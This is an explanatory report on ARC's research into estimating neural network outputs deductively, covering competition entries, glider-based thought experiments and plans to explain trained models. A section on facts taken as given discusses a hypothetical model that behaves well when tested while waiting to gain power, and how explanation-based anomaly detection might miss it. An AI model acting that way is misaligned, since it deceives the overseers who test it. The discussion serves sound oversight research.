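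The activations in the last layer vary little between inputs. Their variance is about 0.0405, according to one entrant's calibration quoted by jamesrahenry, while their average square is about 1.

Tracking more cumulants doesn't necessarily help. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports that ARC's algorithm with K = 3 had an error of 0.29 with 4 layers but about 85 with 32. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, measured an error of 62.8 for K = 2, which tracks only means and covariances. The two 32-layer errors may come from different networks, but they don't suggest that tracking third cumulants improved the estimate.

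### Correct values that make the estimate worse

James Henry, who also wrote the survey under his username, tested where the error comes from. When he gave covariance propagation the true statistics of the inputs to the last layer, its error was 1.16. Plain sampling would need about 35,000 runs to match that. When the estimator computed these statistics itself, starting from the first layer, its error was 60, so nearly all of the error came from earlier layers.

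Henry then replaced some of the estimator's values with the true ones at every layer:

| Values replaced | Final error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| none | 60 |
| means | 1.64 |
| variances | 180 |
| all covariances | 100 |

Correcting the covariances alone makes the estimate worse because their errors partly cancel the errors in the means. The same thing happened when he corrected for omitted cumulants. Over a single layer, corrections based on the true third and fourth cumulants reduced the error in the means from 2.7 to 0.015, and similar corrections also made the variances and covariances more accurate. But applying all these corrections at every layer of the running estimator raised the final error from 63 to 88.

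Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, reports an apparently opposite result. Supplying the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron reduced the error from 105.5 to 0.211. But Pepper used them to correct only the means, while Henry corrected both the means and the covariances. Judging by Henry's table, this difference could explain the disagreement, but neither entrant tested it.

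### Corrections fitted to the estimator's own errors

Henry solved this by fitting corrections to the inaccurate values that the estimator produces. After each layer, linear formulas adjust the means, variances and covariances. The formulas have 16 coefficients per layer, or 512 in all, and the same coefficients apply to every network. The method still uses some sampling, because the formulas need third and fourth cumulants, which it measures by running the network on 4,096 random inputs.

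Henry fitted the coefficients one layer at a time on 40 networks with known statistics. For each layer, he ran the estimator up to that layer with all the earlier corrections in place, then chose the coefficients that best corrected its output. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation learning method that trains a program on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

The corrections reduced the error to an average of 7.45 over ten networks. Henry's figure of an 8.4-fold improvement compares this with an average of 62.8 for ARC's K = 2 algorithm over 40 networks. He had already used the ten networks to check five successive designs. A cleaner test used 56 networks that had played no part in the design, and the error on these was 8.13 with the corrections and 75.5 without them, a 9.3-fold improvement.

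The official grader measured an error of 5.89 for this entry. Its score was originally 0.997 but rose to 1.77 when the organizers changed how they count operations, well above the Monte Carlo comparison's 0.647.

About half of the remaining error came from noise in the measured cumulants. Henry tried to reduce this noise with a filter that pulled the measurements toward typical values. The filter removed 0.42 of variance but added 6.6 of squared bias, so the total error roughly doubled. As in the recurrence, a small consistent error increased the total error more than a larger random one did.

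He also tried to compute the third cumulants without sampling. The computed values were off by 43%, compared with 3% for the values from 4,096 runs. Using the computed values instead made the correction 4.5 times less accurate over one layer.

### A rule trained end to end

Pepper's estimator does not run the network on any inputs. From layer to layer, it carries:

- the mean of every neuron;
- the second moment of every pair, meaning the average of their product;
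- estimates of third cumulants of the form κ(a, a, b), where one neuron appears twice;
- 32 further numbers per neuron, whose meaning is left to training.

Tracking all the third cumulants would use between 1.4 and 3.4 times the budget, whereas tracking only those with a repeated neuron uses about 1.5% of it. But the values of the repeated-neuron cumulants depend on the omitted ones. In layers 17 to 31, the estimates of the repeated-neuron cumulants captured about half of the variation in their true values (an R² of 0.50), compared with an R² of 0.93 when the estimator tracked the full set.

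The update rule combines formulas with learned corrections. Pepper, who lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained all the corrections together on about 499,000 random networks. Training minimized only the error in the last layer's averages, so it did not reward accurate covariances or cumulants during propagation.

The official grader measured an error of 15.0 and a score of 1.95. Pepper claims a 4.8-fold improvement over the same program with its learned parts switched off. But the program came to depend on those parts during training, and without them it does worse than ordinary covariance propagation. The improvement over ordinary covariance propagation is about 3.6-fold.

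One learned part took 61% of the computation, but switching it off changed the error by only 0.02%. A correction to the second moments took much less computation and mattered most, and removing it made the error 3.5 times larger. This correction makes the second moments less accurate, but the errors it learned to introduce offset the rule's other errors. In a version of the estimator trained with the correction, substituting the true second moments raised the final error from 18.2 to 25.0.

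Using the variance of 0.0405 for a single run, we can compare the estimators with plain sampling for the same number of operations:

| Estimator | Error | Equivalent number of runs | Error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| covariance propagation (K = 2) | 63 | 520 | 78 |
| Henry's fitted corrections | 7.5 | 8,800 | 4.6 |
| Pepper's trained rule | 15 | 6,100 | 6.6 |
| the trained rule without its unused part | 15 | 2,100 | 19 |

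Before the corrections, covariance propagation was about as accurate as plain sampling at this width and depth. The corrections reduced the error, but in both submitted entries, using the extra computation for more samples would have reduced it further. Even with its unused part removed, Pepper's rule has 1.35 times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling.

### Sampling with fixed directions, and hybrids

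Several of the stronger published entries choose their inputs in advance. The networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses this to split the average into a known factor for the input's length and an average over directions, which requires a set of well-spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses the same directions for every network and reports an error of 0.242 and a score of 0.155, about a quarter of the Monte Carlo figure.

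ARC's working rule still counts this method as sampling, even though it is deterministic. There may also be little room to improve it. jamesrahenry describes an entrant's proof that, for infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can beat it by more than about 0.02% on the proof's measure of error. A much better method would have to adapt to the particular network or give some directions negative weights.

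Hybrid entries use propagation to improve sampling estimates. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* describes one that runs the network on 6,000 inputs and compares the sample's averages at layer 6 with the propagated means, which are still accurate that early. The difference indicates how unrepresentative the sample is. The program uses a regression to estimate the resulting error at the last layer, then subtracts it. A later layer would predict the output better, but the propagated means are less reliable there. The entry scored 0.290, less than half the Monte Carlo score.

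*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) reverses the order, using quasi-Monte Carlo sampling for the first 31 layers, then computing the last layer analytically and applying a trained correction. A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes a weighted average of the estimates from covariance propagation (0.75) and sampling (0.25). The reported error is about 25% below the baseline on 100 public networks. Averaging helps when the two errors are nearly unrelated, as Pepper found for the trained rule and a sampler.

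### Better estimates and better explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers separate prizes for the lowest score and for the method that most improves its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in methods that rely on heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimized by language models.

Henry's 512 coefficients are the same for every network, so they cannot explain any particular network's average. They work more like a learned fill-in rule that corrects for the usual effect of omitting cumulants in random networks of this size. This correction makes the estimate more accurate but does not identify which omitted correlations caused the error.

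Fitting the rule to data also makes the method less deductive. The coefficients suit a new network only if it resembles the ones used to fit them, and training could easily change a network so much that it no longer does. Covariance propagation has its own problems with trained networks, but its covariances are at least meant to describe the network. After Pepper's training, the second moments no longer serve that purpose. If we used them for anomaly detection, we would be relying on relationships that the network doesn't have.

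Studying the errors can still reveal what is missing. One group of entrants, Team Puffi, kept ARC's K = 3 method but rebuilt the fourth cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns of change in the covariances. Their rule has some fitted coefficients, but it also specifies which higher-order structure to keep. According to jamesrahenry, its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than K = 3's and 48% lower than K = 4's, with about 1/200 of K = 4's computation. The rule is closer to a better explanation than a general-purpose correction is, although its error was still about eight times that of sampling with fixed directions.

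Keeping the largest terms is not enough to find such patterns. Pepper compressed the full set of third cumulants to 64 directions, which preserved 95% of their total squared size, but the error of the final estimate more than doubled.

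## Trained networks: learning the argument together with the model

For wide random networks, ARC could work out in advance which cumulants would be large. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so the important correlations in a trained network could be anywhere and have to be found. ARC proposes building the argument during training, while the structure is forming.

### A correlation between two sensors

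The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* used the game in a thought experiment about finding the cause of a correlation.

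Scientists who don't know the rules observe two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of timesteps. If their states were independent, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later on 0.0001% of timesteps, but the scientists see this pattern on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They train a model to reproduce the readings. ARC supposes that this model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the readings at A and B. The model therefore produces gliders, which the scientists have never seen.

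With no argument, an estimator treats the cells as independent at every step. If a fraction p of them is alive, and q = 1 − p, the fraction alive one step later is

84p³q⁶ + 56p⁴q⁵.

Starting from 10%, this gives 4.8%, then 0.7%, then 0.003%. The first figure is exact because the starting cells are independent. The later ones fall much too fast, since live cells tend to occur next to each other after the first step, and some small groups are stable. The estimate also treats A and B as independent, so it doesn't account for the hundredfold excess.

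ARC then adds the argument that a glider could produce the pattern. The starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at any given place. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty, in which case it passes through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This argument raises the estimated frequency of the pattern from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, or 40% of the true value. The argument omits gliders that form later, and it underestimates how often debris blocks the path.

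As a tracked set, this argument would roughly be one group of five cells for each step, moving along the diagonal. These groups matter because the rules preserve this particular pattern, and a cutoff by order would not single them out.

The example also shows why it helps to have one fixed argument for a behavior. ARC's anomaly test flags a new input if some argument explains nearly all of the usual correlation but not the new case. For any fact that is true of the new input but rare in training, such as a certain combination of distant cells, we can split the glider argument into "gliders when this fact holds" and "gliders when it doesn't", and keep only the second part. That part still explains almost all of the correlation but not the new input, so the test would flag every glider. One repair ARC suggests is to find a single argument first and then consider only parts of it. An argument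 that doesn't refer to the distant cells might not split this way.

### Searching in step with training

Nobody can inspect billions of weights by eye, the way a person could spot a glider on the grid. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from late 2022, identifies the search for explanations as the main technical risk in ARC's plan, but argues that the search may be feasible. Once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to score one, finding a good explanation is an optimization problem, like training, so we can compare how difficult the two are.

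Suppose that an argument never needs more parameters than the model it explains. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" are correlated would then need at most 175 billion. ARC considers three ways of finding the model:

- With exhaustive search, trying every possible argument takes no longer than trying every possible model.
- With local search, which tries small random changes and keeps those that help, the same comparison has to hold at every step. When a change to the model makes the current argument inadequate, a change of no greater size must be enough to repair it.
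- Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but ARC thought the approach would very plausibly extend to it if it worked for local search.

The comparison for local search suggests why the argument should grow alongside the model. Suppose training makes 1,000 changes of 30 bits each. Finding each 30-bit repair to the argument by random guessing takes about a billion tries, so finding all 1,000 takes about 10¹². Guessing the whole argument at once after training could take 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries.

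The Game of Life is a counterexample to the assumption that arguments are smaller than models. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of a correlation might involve a pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds by counting the work of running the model as well as finding it. Gliders can produce a large correlation only because they often appear in random grids, so a search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates should find them.

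This leads to the conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample. It argued that if the conjecture failed, even a classifier trained on perfect labels might be unable to feasibly tell a safe action from one that merely tampers with the sensors. In that case, the model itself would in a sense not "know" the difference.

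In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC considers it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network computes, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than finding the behavior in the first place.

### Facts to take as given

An explanation of how a network trained on real data behaves has to take some regularities in the data as given. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and nothing inside the network explains why the two names go together.

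A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 described this in a forum essay as the point where the project was most likely to fail. If an argument can take "Obama follows Barack" as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it. Such an argument would be useless, because a model that only pretends to be safe also behaves well when tested.

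ARC planned to use a loss function to measure how important each fact was to explain, rather than draw a strict line between the two kinds of fact. The search would start with facts that were important and easy to explain, and would stop after a fixed percentage of the computation that training took.

The critic doubted that the budget would go to the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better. But a loss function that rewards this connection could make the search rediscover Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned. There is no limit to how much work such discoveries could take, and the budget might run out before the search found that the model behaves well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to gain power.

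Restricting the search to the model's own reasoning would not solve this. The critic pointed out that reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge of the world, and that a model's habits may have causes that don't appear in its reasoning, as people's habits do.

ARC also considered attaching a slow but reliable catastrophe detector to the model and explaining why the combined system so rarely reports a catastrophe. Only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output would then need explaining. According to the critic, ARC had no method for working backward through the detector to identify those parts.

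One reply compared the proposed loss function to training. A network also has limited capacity, and nobody specifies which facts it should memorize and which it should derive from more general ones. Gradient descent settles this by lowering the loss. Minimizing a suitable loss over arguments might lead to the same choices, treating a fact as basic only to the extent that training does. Deliberate deception would not count as basic, because it follows from the model's other beliefs and goals.

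The critic agreed that training allocates capacity well, and described it as approximately a preference for simple models combined with evidence from the data. But that combination does not reliably prevent scheming. The loss over arguments would have to favor using capacity to explain a scheme that has no effect on training performance, but not to explain countless other things that also have no effect. The critic saw no way to obtain that preference.

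This objection seems stronger than the reply. The comparison with gradient descent gives a reason to expect an efficient explanation of the model's performance, but the most worrying behavior may contribute nothing to it. An ARC researcher in the discussion at first hoped to postpone the question of regularities, but later conceded that no realistic application could avoid it.

Another problem is that most training computation goes into learning to predict text, before anyone trains the model for a particular task. ARC would have to start building the explanation at that stage, in a form general enough to cover whatever the model is later trained to do. If a company reused an old base model, ARC would have missed the period when most of the model's structure formed.

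### One argument for the whole network

In 2026, a reply from ARC appeared under the same essay, apparently from its returning executive director. It describes a different kind of estimator. ARC had previously imagined a single estimator that takes a quantity X and an argument π. It now imagines a family of them,

Gₘ(X | π),

where m is the amount of computation available.

If X is a random quantity, π can be empty, and the estimate should become more accurate as m increases. The method for wide random networks already behaves this way, and its maximum order K sets the amount of computation. If X has structure, π has to describe that structure. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single argument of about the same size that can answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may require another n bits of argument.

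Under this plan, nobody has to decide which behaviors to explain, or whether the dangerous behavior should take priority over facts about gravity. But ARC has taken on a larger task, because the argument must cover all the structure that training has put into the network. The argument leaves out the many unstructured details, which the estimator handles by computing for longer.

The reply also narrows the facts to take as given. ARC had once expected these to include some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. An estimator should be able to work out how much a model's chance of beating a given opponent falls when it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing a number of games.

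Only data from an unknown source still requires assumptions, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack". Stating that a particular model always behaves well takes about as much information as describing the model itself, so a learner biased toward simple hypotheses would not adopt that assumption. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to model. It proposes to learn everything needed to predict the model's loss, because the model learned by reducing that loss. ARC has not tested this, and the critic did not respond in detail because they were no longer close enough to the work.

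In the original proposal, an argument was a list of correlations for estimating one quantity, and an empty list always gave the same crude estimate. In the new version, the estimator improves by itself as its budget grows, and the argument supplies structure that the estimator would take too long to discover. The argument could still include lists of correlations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives two examples of possible advice: which covariances to track when there is no time to compute them all, and which third-order correlations are important.

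The size limit allows many pairs but few larger groups. If the argument can have one entry per weight, the million weights between two layers of 1,000 neurons allow a million entries, more than enough to list every pair in a layer. But a layer also has about 166 million triples, and fewer than 1% of them would fit.

### The matching sampling principle

For trained networks, the matching sampling principle has to allow for an argument. If it only requires an estimator with a good argument to do at least as well as sampling in the same time, an argument that simply contains the answer would satisfy it.

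ARC closes the loophole by giving the network two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The argument can depend on the network's parameters θ but not on c, and the estimator has to perform well for random contexts. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an argument π no larger than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

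1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random samples.

Random contexts can separate arguments that give the same answer to a single question. Take the earlier circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), and add a switch to each input:

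(c₁z₁ + c₂z₂)(c₁z₁ − c₂z₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average over z₁ and z₂ is c₁² − c₂². The empty list always gives 0, which is correct in two of the four contexts and wrong by 1 in the others, so its mean squared error is 1/2. The variance of one run, averaged over the contexts, is 2. The empty list is therefore only as accurate as four samples, while the complete list is exact in every context.

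The principle is plausible because a discrepancy too large to be chance should have a cause. ARC considers a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits, for which mean propagation estimates an average output of 0.5 when the true value is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates use the same input, and an argument can include this fact. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The argument then only needs to specify which bits matter, and the estimator can check all their settings.

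If there is time to check only 512 settings, the estimator counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. When the outputs behave like coin tosses, its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. This improvement is small, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

*Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on ARC's work, calls the principle a conjecture. This version is also a conjecture, and it is not fully formal because "mechanistic" is still undefined.

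### Finding the argument, and trusting it

A good argument is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an argument. E can take at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and the inequality has to hold on average over seeds as well as contexts. Since E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and update the argument as the weights change. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total running time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

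The estimator may have to use parts of the argument that it can't verify. Suppose T generates many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The selection alone will make that average higher than the network's structure suggests. E can record this in the argument, but there may be no short way to verify it from the weights. The original lists avoided this problem because they contained no values. ARC accepts unverifiable advice because the accuracy guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including E. Requiring verifiable advice would, in ARC's version, multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the size of θ, which would be impractical for a large network.

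The argument π might be a compression of the network, meaning a shorter program that quickly reconstructs it. The estimator would check that the program does this, then apply a method designed for random parameters to the program. For example, the earlier network that copies one input into 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 identical weights, which compress to a single instruction. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the network compressible. It is unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression during training.

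### First attempts with training

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network uses a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the second-layer weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

ARC approximates the final weighted sum by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's Hermite coefficients as the argument, which therefore consists of numbers rather than a list of terms to compute. The argument fits within the size limit if the number of samples to match, 1/ε², is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC believes it could learn the coefficients alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then compute the cumulants of the weighted sum, each an infinite sum of products of coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate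 these sums by brute force for extremely wide layers but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

A different experiment used the estimator to do the training. In *mechanistic distillation*, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a small "student" network learns to imitate a random "teacher". The teacher had width 16 and the student width 8, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, which for a teacher output A and a student output B is

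E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

ARC combined the two networks into one with 24 neurons per hidden layer and gave both halves the same input. It then used covariance propagation (K = 2) to estimate every term in the formula, and trained the student by gradient descent on the resulting estimate.

The argument has to track the covariances between the two networks. If we set them to zero, the estimated loss is lowest when B has the right mean and no variance, so the student would learn to output a constant. Tracking them lowers the estimated loss when the student's output varies with the teacher's.

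Mechanistic distillation worked, but over 256 steps it was slightly less efficient than ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which took comparable computation. ARC suggests two possible reasons. The estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. The estimator's errors are also consistent from step to step, whereas sampling errors vary and can average out over many updates. The experiment shows that a deductive estimate can be used to train a very small network. It did not involve learning an argument, because covariance propagation tracked every pair.

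*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests separating a partly trained network's weights into structured and random components, but leaves this to future work. An example shows what the separation might achieve. Suppose that in a layer of width 1,000, training gives every neuron in the next layer a weight of 1 on the same ReLU neuron. If that ReLU neuron's input is a standard Gaussian, its output has a third cumulant of about 0.33, and it contributes that amount to the joint third cumulant of any three neurons in the next layer. In a random network, such cumulants are typically of order 1/1,000.

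The structured component here is only 1,000 of the million weights. An argument could identify the neuron so that the estimator tracks its higher cumulants and applies the random-network rules to the other 999,000 weights. This is easy because we planted the structure. ARC expects that finding such structure in a real network will probably require access to the training history.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* puts these pieces in order: monitor training to detect new structure, convert that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Explaining trained models automatically was still a goal in mid-2026. *Returning to ARC* estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious aims before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. It also says that if the approach is going to fail,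 there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
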